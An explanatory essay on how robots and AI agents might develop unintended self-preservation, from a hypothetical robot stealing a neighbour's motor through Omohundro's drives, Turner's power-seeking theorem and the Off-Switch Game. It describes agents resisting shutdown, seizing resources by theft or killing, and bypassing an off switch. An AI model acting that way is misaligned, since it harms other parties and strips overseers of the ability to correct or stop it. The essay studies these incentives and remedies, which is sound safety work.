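# Unintended self-preservation in robots and the harm it could do to other machines

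## The ambush example and what would have to be true for it to happen

Self-preservation in a robot is behaviour that keeps the machine operating, whether or not the machine feels or wants anything. Engineers build in much of this behaviour deliberately. It becomes a safety problem when a robot keeps itself running in a way that nobody planned and that damages something else, possibly another robot. Suppose a warehouse robot has a failing motor. Instead of stopping, it waits beside an aisle until a robot of the same model comes past, pins that robot down, removes its motor and installs it in itself. The second machine, the donor robot, no longer runs.

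The example is hypothetical. No documented case of it has come to light, and it has no known author. The closest published precedent seems to be *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (Laing, Cliff, Freitas and colleagues, 1982), a NASA study of lunar factories that would build copies of themselves. An appendix of ideas left unexplored for lack of time notes that competing machines might take others apart and "cannibalize the parts". Elsewhere, the study describes something closer to an ambush, in which a machine gives the signal that related machines use to recognise each other, gets close to a machine fooled by the signal, and then disables and dismantles it. The study's argument is about populations and doesn't involve a machine with a broken motor. A program that wins resources by false signals leaves more copies of itself, so such programs become common.

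### Intended and unintended self-preservation

Some self-preservation in robots is harmless. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher, of the University of Edinburgh, starts with his robot vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charging station without any sign of panic. He distinguishes this from fear of death, which he says would require a sense of time and some kind of feeling. A vacuum cleaner needs neither to find its charger. He also considers the behaviour useful, because a robot without it would damage itself in avoidable accidents and would not go for repairs. His reasons closely resemble the thinking behind Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which says that a robot must protect its own existence within the limits of human safety and human orders.

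The robot in the ambush is going for repairs too. Its behaviour is unintended because its designers and operators neither specified nor ordered it, and would have ruled it out had they thought of it. The mechanism can be the same as in intended self-preservation. If two robot vacuum cleaners share one charger and the one with the emptier battery shoves the other off the contacts, it may be following a rule its designers wrote and were happy with, which is to get to the charger when the battery is low.

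### Objective, reward and policy

Three terms from robotics and machine learning help explain where such behaviour would come from. An objective is what the designers have set the robot to achieve, usually written as a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as parcels delivered or energy used. A reward is a number that the robot's software receives after each step to measure how well it is doing, and the usual aim is to maximise the total. A policy is the rule that determines what the robot does next, based on what it senses.

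*Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) gives a simple example of a policy for a simulated delivery rover chased by a drone. The rover computes a risk score from four equally weighted factors: how fast the gap is closing, the drone's sound, the drone's speed, and the rover's own battery. In the version the paper describes, the rover continues its delivery while the score is below a first threshold. Above that it flees towards its destination, above a higher threshold it flees in zigzags, and above the highest it looks for somewhere to hide. The policy draws on animal escape behaviour partly because escaping does not harm the pursuer.

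People wrote that policy by hand, and anyone can read off what the rover will do at a given score. In reinforcement learning, the designers write the reward, and a training program tries many actions and shifts the policy towards those that brought in more of it. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance. Some newer robots are even further from a fixed list of rules. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes machines, now moving into hospitals and homes, that run on foundation models, the internet-trained models behind chatbots. Told to clean up a spill in the kitchen, such a robot interprets the room, works out what the person meant and makes a plan on the spot. An engineer could not look up in its code what it would do about a worn motor.

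The ambush would have to come from a policy doing something its designers did not directly reward. A delivery robot might earn one point per parcel, deliver twenty parcels a day and get no points for survival. Waiting three days for a technician would still lose it sixty points, so a policy that gets it moving sooner scores higher. If the robot gets its new motor from a neighbouring robot, the lost deliveries reduce the neighbour's score, not its own.

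The robot would still have to happen to discover during training that it could take parts from other machines. If it never had another machine's motor within reach, it would have had no chance to learn to take one. A foundation model might not need that practice, since people have written a great deal about swapping parts between machines, but planning a theft takes much more than knowing that parts can be swapped.

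### The four conditions

For the example to happen as described, four things have to hold:

1. The robot's decisions favour its own continued operation.
2. It needs a component.
3. Another robot carries a compatible one.
4. Nothing in its decision rule counts the other robot's loss.

A robot's decisions could come to favour its continued operation in three ways. First, designers may build the tendency in. Laing and colleagues thought that very advanced machines working on their own might need "primitive survival instincts". Second, it may arise as a means to another goal. Omohundro (2008) argued that an intelligent system treats impediments to its goals as problems to solve, and a dead motor would impede nearly anything a mobile robot might have to do. Third, selection may produce it, when people copy the controllers that last longest or score best. Discover's *To Win the Evolutionary Race,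 Robots Learn to Deceive* describes an experiment in which researchers scored robots for staying beside a paper disc that stood for food, and copied the best performers' neural networks, with random changes, into the next generation.

The ambush best fits a robot whose score depends on its particular body continuing to function, with no credit for work another body does in its place. Fisher points out that an AI with a backup of its mind can sacrifice its body, since it can move to a new one. A central program that runs every robot in a warehouse loses some capacity when one motor fails, but it can send another robot to do the job.

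The robot must recognize that it needs a component and let that need affect its decisions. It cannot act on a worn motor that it cannot diagnose, and it has little reason to look elsewhere if there is a spare in the stockroom. So this condition is easiest to meet where people seldom go. Laing and colleagues wanted their remote machines to repair themselves and one another, and to judge when a machine had reached the end of its useful life, with little or no human help. A machine with those duties would already have much of the diagnostic skill the ambush requires.

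Finding a compatible part is not hard in a fleet of identical robots. In the NASA study, Laing and colleagues expected machines to tolerate and repair others built like themselves and to dismantle those built differently, because a program that made them do this would spread at the expense of programs that didn't. The ambush example conflicts with that argument, because a robot that needs a motor can use one from a neighbour built like itself.

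As for the other robot's loss, Fisher's own sketch of a decision rule shows how easily it can drop out of the sum. He has the robot add up

κ₁ ΣΔH + κ₂ ΣΔW + κ₃ ΔM

where ΔH is the change that an action makes to the health of each human it affects, ΔW the change to that human's well-being, material well-being included, and ΔM the change to the health of the robot's own mind. The κs are weights. The idea is that the robot may take any action that leaves the total no worse. Earlier in the essay Fisher wants limits on what an AI may do to other AIs as well as to people and property, but the formula has no separate term for them. A donor robot enters it only as somebody's property, through the owner's material loss.

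A robot following Fisher's rule would also gain little from an ambush. The rule values the mind highly and the body only modestly, and a new motor does nothing for a mind that has a safe backup. Fisher also presents the formula as an outline to which designers can add costs as new situations turn up.

Taken literally, the condition about the other robot's loss is stricter than necessary for the ambush to happen. A rule that counted the loss could still favour taking the motor if it gave the loss little enough weight. A flat prohibition on opening up other machines, if it held, would stop even a robot that gave the loss no weight.

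Even if all four conditions hold, they give the robot only a reason to take the motor and an opportunity to do so. It may lack the strength or tools to remove the motor, and the part may not be worth the effort. The conditions also don't explain why the robot would lie in wait, since it could remove the motor without waiting if it found the donor switched off in a charging bay. An ambush makes sense only if the donor would otherwise drive off, resist or raise an alarm, and if the first robot's policy takes those reactions into account. These requirements are demanding, so an ambush is less likely than quiet removal from a robot that is standing still.

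### Stripping for parts, and attacks under orders

Authorised cannibalisation, in which an owner decides to strip one machine to repair another, is an ordinary maintenance practice. *Applications*, another part of the NASA study, calls for a theory of large machine populations that could determine, among many other things, when to sacrifice a machine in good condition for its parts. Whoever makes that decision for the whole system considers the effects on both machines, including the donor's lost work.

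Laing and colleagues proposed a demonstration in which robots assemble one another from a stock of parts. To run it again, the operators would order the robots to take one another apart and return the parts to the depot. One robot might then unscrew parts from another, and on video this would look the same as a theft.

Harm done under a standing permission is harder to classify. The NASA team discussed Freeman Dyson's scenario of self-copying machines at sea, in which wrecks from collisions pile up along the coast and other machines cannibalise them to clear the mess. They listed the proper recognition of "dead" machines as one of the difficulties. A scavenger that mistakes a parked robot for a wreck need not be acting out of self-preservation. But if its own repairs depend on the parts it recovers, training could make it more likely to treat doubtful cases as dead. It would then be stripping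 working robots under a permission that its owner gave for wrecks, which would be much like the ambush except that the scavenger would not lie in wait.

Designers can also intend robots to harm each other. Laing and colleagues suggested, as one means of population control, machines that would duel or cannibalize each other when crowding became too severe. The intended destruction might be considerable.

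An attack that a human orders is also different, because the aim comes from the person. But the order has to cover the attack itself. If an owner tells a robot to stay in service whatever happens, and the robot takes a neighbour's motor to do so, the theft still counts as unintended because the owner didn't specify the means. The drone in the simulation by Chiu and colleagues is a clearer case of an ordered attack. It chases the rover because the researchers programmed it to close the distance, in the role of a thief or vandal, and catching the rover does nothing for the drone's own upkeep. One version of the drone does protect itself by allowing for its limited battery, and breaks off the chase after a while so that it can get back to base.

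## Survival drives that designers build in

A built-in survival drive is a rule, penalty or internal variable that designers use to make a robot protect itself. Their reasons are mostly economic. Chiu and colleagues point out that safety research has concentrated on people, although a robot and its load are valuable property exposed to theft and vandalism. Fisher adds that destroying a machine for little gain wastes knowledge as well as hardware, and he wants robots to have reflexes against collisions, heat and electrical faults. Long monitoring jobs also outlast a robot's battery charge, and Notomista and Egerstedt (2019) argue in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* that better hardware alone will never let a robot run forever.

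None of these reasons requires harming another machine. Whether a survival drive could lead to that depends on what triggers it, what the robot can then do, and whether the robot's decision takes other machines into account. Five designs differ widely on all three.

### Asimov's Third Law

The oldest design comes from fiction, in the Laws of Robotics that Isaac Asimov drew up in 1940 with the editor John W. Campbell. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two. Clarke (1993), who treats the stories as engineering thought experiments in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, calls the result a robotic survival instinct.

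Asimov's Third Law doesn't specify a sensor or a trigger. The robot has to recognise a threat to its existence, which requires some concept of its own existence, and then work out a response. Only the ranking of the laws limits that response. The robot cannot defend itself in a way that would injure a human, and it apparently has to obey an order not to resist being dismantled. In the later novels, the Third Law is stronger on some planets, and a robot there would question an order to destroy itself.

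Clarke expects people to want to scrap old robots, because adapting existing software is much harder than writing new software, and he expects the robots to resist under the Third Law. But under the law's 1940 wording, an explicit human order should overcome that resistance, so his worry applies mainly to robots with the strengthened law or to cases where nobody gives the order.

The ranking can also fail to produce a decision. In "Runaround", the story that introduced the laws, a robot called Speedy goes to fetch selenium on Mercury. As Robohub retells it, a toxic gas near the selenium threatens Speedy, so it retreats, then returns to carry out the order once it is out of danger. Clarke explains that the order is weak and Speedy's tendency to protect itself is strong, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. He proposes that robots detect such a deadlock and then either choose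 arbitrarily or move a short way in any direction and reconsider.

Nothing in the 1940 laws protects one robot from another. Suppose the warehouse robot with the failing motor obeyed them. Taking a neighbour's motor injures no human, unless the owner's financial loss counts as harm, and Clarke shows how hard "harm" is to define. If nobody has ordered the robot to leave other machines alone, the Second Law doesn't forbid the theft either. The Third Law could then require it, because the robot must preserve itself and may have no other way to do so. The neighbour has the same duty and must resist, which gives the first robot a reason to take it by surprise. A standing order to leave other robots alone would prevent this, since orders outrank survival, but someone would have to foresee the problem and give the order.

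Clarke noticed part of this gap. He thinks the laws suit robots that have little to do with one another but "fail to address the management of large numbers of robots". He suggests two more laws, which would require a robot to obey the robots placed above it and to protect them, if necessary by sacrificing itself. One of his reasons is that a robot protects itself when it protects a machine it depends on. But both laws cover only a robot's superiors, so they would not require two delivery robots of equal rank to obey or protect each other. Robots gain protection another way in Asimov's novels, where two advanced robots come to recognise each other as human for the purposes of the laws. Clarke sees this as a threat to people, because robots that can redefine "human" could end up applying the word only to themselves.

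He concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories are weak evidence for such a general claim, because Asimov needed laws that would go wrong in interesting ways, but they are better evidence of what the wording of the laws leaves out.

### A rover that can only run away

Chiu and colleagues' simulated delivery rover has a much narrower drive. Its risk score uses four cues, three of which are the distance to a drone and the drone's sound and speed, both calculated from that distance. The program calculates sound as 60 divided by the distance, and speed from the change in distance over two seconds. It then fits a slope through five successive values of each cue. A rising slope adds to the risk, and a falling one counts as zero. The fourth cue is the battery, which adds more risk as it drains.

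Chiu and colleagues compared three versions of the rover. One could flee, zigzag or hide, one could only flee, and one had no protection. In each run, the rover faced either a persistent drone with unlimited battery or a cautious drone that eventually turned back. Each pairing of rover and drone was tested on the same 150 randomly generated layouts, for a total of 900 runs of up to 80 seconds. The drone captured the rover if it came within 15 centimetres.

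| Drone | Rover's protection | Reached destination | Captured | Distance grew, out of runs without capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Flee, zigzag or hide | 116 | 32 | 97 of 118 |
| Persistent | Flee only | 138 | 12 | 114 of 138 |
| Persistent | None | 138 | 11 | not counted |
| Cautious | Flee, zigzag or hide | 143 | 6 | 87 of 144 |
| Cautious | Flee only | 145 | 2 | 60 of 148 |
| Cautious | None | 145 | 5 | not counted |

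These are counts of runs, and Chiu and colleagues give no distances in metres, so a run in which the gap grew slightly counts the same as one in which the rover got far away. There was also little room for improvement, because the unprotected rover usually arrived anyway. It drove at 0.5 metres per second, as fast as the drone flew, while a fleeing rover went twice as fast.

Against the persistent drone, the full set of behaviours caused more captures than it prevented. It saved the rover in 8 of the 11 layouts where the unprotected version had been caught, but led to capture in 29 of the 138 where the unprotected version had arrived safely. Heading for the hiding place sometimes took the rover closer to the drone. In other runs the risk score kept rising and falling, and the rover went back and forth between hiding and delivering while the drone caught up. The published settings are also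 puzzling. The thresholds for zigzagging and hiding are 30 and 40, but each cue is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, so the weighted total cannot exceed 1. The rover still zigzagged and hid.

The score does not include the drone's condition. The drone is safe because the few actions available to the rover don't harm it. Chiu and colleagues considered two more animal tactics for such a rover, playing dead by shutting down and dropping the parcel as a distraction, and neither would hurt a pursuer. If a designer added ramming, the same score that triggers flight could trigger it too. Whether a survival drive that ignores other machines is dangerous therefore depends largely on the actions attached to it.

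### Machines that regulate their own bodies

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a "meta-goal" of its own, not just as a set of responses to threats. Their model is homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their body states within limits compatible with life. A robot built this way would monitor its own body and act to correct any departure from the safe range. Man and Damasio draw on soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials.

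They expect three benefits. The machines would have equivalents of feelings, they would function better across a range of environments, and researchers could use them to study consciousness, intelligence and feeling.

In his essay, Fisher objects to the first benefit. He thinks a fear of dying might stop a machine from doing what is right from a wider point of view, and that it may be safest to build machines that avoid damage rationally without fearing death. The second benefit would need testing. Neither benefit resolves a more basic problem. Every variable the robot regulates belongs to its own body, so a neighbour's failing motor does not disturb its balance.

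Man later examined this difficulty with a colleague. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained simulated agents with a reward based on homeostasis:

reward = β(D<sub>t</sub> − D<sub>t+1</sub>)

D is the agent's drive, a number that grows as the agent's internal state moves away from the desired value, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. The agent earns reward when a step brings its internal state closer to the desired value and loses reward when a step takes it further away.

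In the simplest experiment, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the agent with the food. When only its own energy mattered, it rarely passed any food. When it could also see its partner's energy, the result was similar. Sharing appeared only when they added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own:

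D = D<sub>own</sub> + 0.5 D<sub>partner</sub>

Agents with this coupling kept themselves and their partners running for long periods. Those that couldn't see their partner's energy did this by passing food very often, while those that could see it learned to pass food when the partner needed it. The same pattern held in two settings where agents moved around. In one, an agent whose energy fell too far could not move again until the other fed it, somewhat like a stalled robot waiting for a repair.

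This is the most direct evidence on whether homeostatic agents take other machines' welfare into account, and by default they don't. Knowing that its partner was in trouble didn't change an agent's behavior until that trouble affected the agent's own reward. The experiment is still very different from the ambush. The agents were very simple, and Yoshida and Man could observe neglect but not attack, because the agent with the food could withhold it but had no way to take anything from its partner.

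### Keeping a battery above a safe level

Robotics researcher Magnus Egerstedt treats survival as a constraint that a robot must meet while doing other tasks. His *Robot Ecology* uses ideas from ecology to design robots for long deployments in places such as farms, where the environment can supply their energy. According to UCI's *Taking It Easy*, some of his robots are deliberately slow, partly for self-preservation.

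Notomista and Egerstedt give the mathematics for a battery. Let E be its charge, E<sub>min</sub> the lowest safe level and E<sub>chg</sub> the level at which it counts as full. They define

h = (E<sub>chg</sub> − E)(E − E<sub>min</sub>)

This number is positive while the charge is between the two levels and zero when it reaches either of them. The robot must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −c₁h

where c₁ is a positive constant. So h may fall, but it must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and it can never become negative. To take made-up figures, let the safe minimum be 20%, full be 100%, and c₁ be 1 per hour. At 30% charge the battery may lose at most about 12 percentage points an hour. At 21% the limit is about one point an hour, and at 20% the charge may not fall at all.

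A robot cannot command its battery to fill. It can only drive somewhere, and its position determines whether it charges, so the motor command does not appear in the condition above. Notomista and Egerstedt get round this by applying the same idea twice. They define h₂ = dh/dt + c₁h and require dh₂/dt ≥ −c₂h₂, with c₂ another positive constant. The motor command does appear in this second condition. At each moment the controller then chooses the command u that minimises

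‖u − û‖²

while satisfying the condition, where û is the command that the task calls for. With plenty of charge the robot just does its task. When the charge gets close to the minimum, the condition sends it to a charging area, and a further, softer requirement keeps it there until the battery is nearly full. The model assumes that the battery always drains at its fastest rate, which leaves a margin for error.

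When a robot's task conflicts with its survival, survival takes priority, so the robot does not follow a task command that would run its battery flat. *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems*, a 2018 paper on the same approach, describes this as "trading task execution for survivability". Asimov's robots have the opposite ranking, with human orders above their own survival.

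This design protects other robots to a limited extent. For a team, Notomista and Egerstedt require every robot's battery to stay within its limits, which rules out draining one robot to save another. But each robot's condition contains only its own position and charge, so the calculation splits into a separate problem for each robot, and none involves giving up a place at the charger for a neighbour. The model also allows any number of robots to charge in the same spot without slowing one another down. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) reports a laboratory trial in which six robots shared six charging stations, which hardly tests what happens when chargers are scarce.

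Two more robots moved through the area in that trial, and the six had to avoid them as obstacles. This rule would do more to prevent an ambush than the battery mathematics would, because a robot that has to keep clear of other machines cannot hold one down and remove its motor. The rule would protect any other obstacle equally well. Engineers who wanted their robots to repair one another would have to relax it.

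The battery condition also does not cover a worn motor. Engineers could add a similar condition for the motor's health, and the robot would then need a way to restore it. Neighbouring robots would matter only if the engineers' model included them as a source of motors, as it now includes charging stations as a source of energy. Even then, Notomista and Egerstedt's controller computes each command for the present moment and does not plan ahead, so it is badly suited to waiting for another robot to come within reach.

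### What Fisher's formula counts

Fisher's formula covers all of a robot's decisions. It weighs changes in the health of the people affected, their well-being (ΔW, which includes their property) and the health of the robot's own mind. Fisher gives no values for the weights.

Fisher's rule is unclear about whether a higher total is better or worse. He describes each change as a cost, and then says that the agent should choose an action that "does not decrease this overall cost". Taken literally, this would rule out making anyone healthier and allow any amount of injury. But he prefers "not decrease" to "increase" because a duty to increase the total would produce overbearing helpers, which makes sense only if a higher total is better. The sensible reading is therefore that each change is positive when things improve, and that an action is acceptable if the total does not fall.

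On this reading, the formula can permit theft. Suppose two robots belong to different people and each earns its owner 100 dollars a day. The first breaks down and takes the second one's motor. Its owner regains 100 dollars a day, and the other owner loses the same amount. Nobody is injured and the first robot's mind is unaffected, so if ΔW records only the earnings, the total is zero. The action is then acceptable, because Fisher deliberately leaves an AI free to pursue its own agenda when the consequences are neutral.

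A fuller account of well-being would probably forbid the theft. The removal might damage the second robot, its owner would be angry, and people would trust their neighbours' robots less. Fisher means ΔW to cover the well-being of human society, so he would presumably want these effects included. But the prohibition then depends on how completely the first robot estimates human losses. The formula also leaves out the second robot's mind, so destroying a memory that nobody had backed up would count only through its effect on people.

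## Survival as a means to another goal

People wrote a rule about survival into Asimov's laws, Egerstedt's battery condition and Fisher's formula, but a machine may also come to protect itself without one. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that intelligent systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully, and gave the example of a chess-playing robot.

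### The chess robot

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the robot a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. Here the number rises with each game the robot wins against a good player, and nothing else affects it. The robot picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

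A robot built to win games can't win any after someone unplugs it, so any future in which that happens scores badly. Preventing the unplugging therefore scores better than allowing it, provided the robot doesn't have to give up too many wins to do so. The robot prevents it even though nobody gave it survival as a goal. Survival has become an instrumental goal, which is a goal that a machine pursues because it helps to achieve another one.

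Suppose the robot would win ten games a day for the next hundred days, but there is a 20% chance its owner will unplug it this morning. If it ignores the danger, it can expect 800 wins. If it spends the first day making sure nobody can unplug it, it can expect 990. But if the chance of unplugging is only 0.5%, ignoring the danger gives 995 expected wins, so the robot does better to keep playing, because it values survival only for the games it can win.

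Omohundro calls such instrumental goals "drives" and says that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Nothing in the chess robot's utility function contradicts them. The function gives no negative weight to murder, so he concludes that the robot would have a reason to kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, complained that very smart people still rejected the argument that a machine with a goal will try to survive in order to achieve it, although his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to his friends. The argument is hard to fault, but it is much less clear that real machines have such goals and plan for them.

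Whether survival helps a robot achieve its goal depends a lot on how far into the future the goal extends. A robot that has to win one game by noon gains nothing from still having power in the evening. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources on the way would only delay the delivery.

The argument also assumes that the machine makes consistent choices. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that powerful systems would become consistent by improving themselves. A system that preferred Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles, wasting time and energy. If it could rewrite its own software, it would have a reason to remove that flaw and others like it, until it behaved as if it were maximising a utility function. A delivery robot that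 cannot rewrite its software would have to get any consistency from its designers or its training.

### From staying on to taking parts

The same calculation applies to resources. More computing power would improve the chess robot's play, and more money would pay for books and tutors. In Omohundro's account, this gives the robot a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The robot also benefits from getting resources early, because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. Omohundro lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that others already have.

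In his talk, Omohundro counts matter among the basic resources, along with space, time and energy, and says that a system would not particularly care whom it hurt to get them. A motor is also a resource, so the drive to stay on and the drive to acquire resources would both lead a robot with a failing motor to seek a replacement. But Omohundro also lists trade as a way to get resources, and his argument gives the robot no reason to prefer stealing a motor to requesting one from the stockroom. The robot would use whichever method lost it the fewest games or parcels.

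Omohundro also expects systems to protect themselves by making copies, because losing one copy then matters less. Similarly, a robot might avoid harming a neighbour that shared its goal, because the neighbour's work would also advance that goal. But he thinks each copy would usually still protect itself, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

*Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), a notice of Omohundro's full paper, quotes his claim that "Most simple utility functions will cause harmful behaviour". Yoshida and Man's experiment gives this some support on a small scale, because their agents rarely fed a partner when the reward covered only their own energy. Omohundro's remedy resembles theirs. He would add terms for the welfare of others to the utility function, and he would also have people enforce laws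 for machines.

Something can be useful to a machine without the machine pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but has no plans to earn it, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Omohundro's chess robot lacks such competing values only because he gave it none. A delivery robot that lost enough points for damaging other machines would have a competing value, so it would not necessarily take a neighbour's motor just because the motor was useful.

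### What Turner and colleagues proved

Omohundro's argument starts from one goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what happens across all the goals a machine could have. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between a fixed set of states, chooses an action at each step and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. Here is a simplified version of their example:

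```
         ┌──> OFF  (the robot stays here for good)
START ───┤
         │           ┌──> A  (it can stay, or move to B)
         └──> ROOM ──┤
                     └──> B  (it can stay, or move to A)
```

The robot can come to rest in OFF, A or B. Suppose that one of them is worth 3 points per step, another 1 point and the last 0. There are six ways to assign these rewards. A robot that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the place worth 3 and stays there. That place is OFF in two of the six cases. In the other four it is A or B, so the robot does best by avoiding shutdown, even though the reward function has no term for survival. With 99 resting places besides OFF, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99 of every 100 cases.

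Turner and colleagues prove more generally that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if the agent can reach at least one other resting state. Here "most" means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour ending up outside shutdown as favour ending up in it. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player. Death leads to one final state, while staying alive leaves thousands open, so most reward functions make it best not to die at once, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

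They also define power, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from it. The average runs over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, OFF has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw, and A has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

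The result about shutdown assumes a finite number of states and an optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy can beat. It also treats shutdown as permanent and considers only the long-run average reward. This last assumption matters for the ambush because a robot that waits three days for a technician loses three days' deliveries and then works as before, so its long-run average doesn't change. The theorem therefore gives no reason for it to take a neighbour's motor. The theorem would be relevant only if nobody was ever going to repair the robot.

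Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking would disempower others.

We can also conclude little about trained machines from the theorem. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. A robot could learn to avoid shutdown or to take a motor only if its training gave it the chance to do so.

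### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad objects to the way the theorem counts. He imagines engineers replacing the single OFF state with a large network of harmless states in which the machine only counts sheep. The machine can move freely around this network, which he calls Dreamland, but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

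Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but then engineers would have an easy way to get a machine out of the way. Or they could reply that a sophisticated machine would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but it means that the number of states on each side of a choice no longer predicts what the machine will do, and the argument about shutdown depended on that number. For example, an engineer could describe a warehouse robot being switched off as one state or as a thousand, one for each place on the floor where it might be standing, without changing how switched off the robot is.

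He also objects that a machine with shuffled rewards is a different machine. A robot whose reward function gives OFF the highest value will shut down, even if most shuffled versions of the function would have kept it running. The shuffled versions would be informative if training were likely to produce any of them, but Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

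Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws its desires at random. He gets a different result from Turner and colleagues because he lets Sia care about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome itself. In a single choice between any two acts, such as staying on and shutting down, Sia is then equally likely to choose either.

Gallow does find a tendency towards acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's, and there are five prizes in all. One plan takes the first prize and four wait, so Sia will probably wait. The same tendency can also lead Sia to risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette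 than with the safe option, so Sia will probably play.

Two other papers question different parts of the reasoning. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its current goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it takes for an act to promote a goal, and argues that two leading answers don't support the conclusions about danger.

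These objections weaken predictions about unknown superintelligences more than predictions about a delivery robot, whose goal is not chosen at random. Its designers reward deliveries, and it cannot make them without a working motor. Gallow says it is fair to think that training for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely, though he sets the point aside. When the goal is known, Omohundro's direct calculation is a better guide than a count over possible goals. That calculation depends on the robot's actual reward, including any penalty for damaging its neighbours.

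### When a machine has reason to accept shutdown

A machine that gains from staying on won't necessarily resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. For example, the chance that somebody presses it might be 20% if the agent leaves it alone and 5% if the agent tries to prevent it. Thornley proves that an agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it.

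One of the proof's six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but it drops the thing when he tells it to. A machine could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down once somebody asks. The ambush similarly requires the first robot to value a working motor without minding how it got one.

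Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, suggest another way to remove the incentive. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the problem, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and then change what the robot is trying to do. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. It has an action in mind whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can press the off switch or let it go ahead. The human receives these payoffs:

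| Robot's choice | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting at once yields U in both columns because the robot has bypassed the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to leave the switch working as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The first term is what the robot expects from waiting. The second is the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

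Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the human always makes the right decision, waiting keeps the good cases and avoids the bad ones, so its expected value is 6 and Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. "The Off-Switch Game" proves that Δ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that its action would have been a mistake.

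The result gets weaker when the human makes errors. If the human in the example makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. At e = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better to bypass the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. A robot that is certain of U has a reason to bypass any human who might make a mistake.

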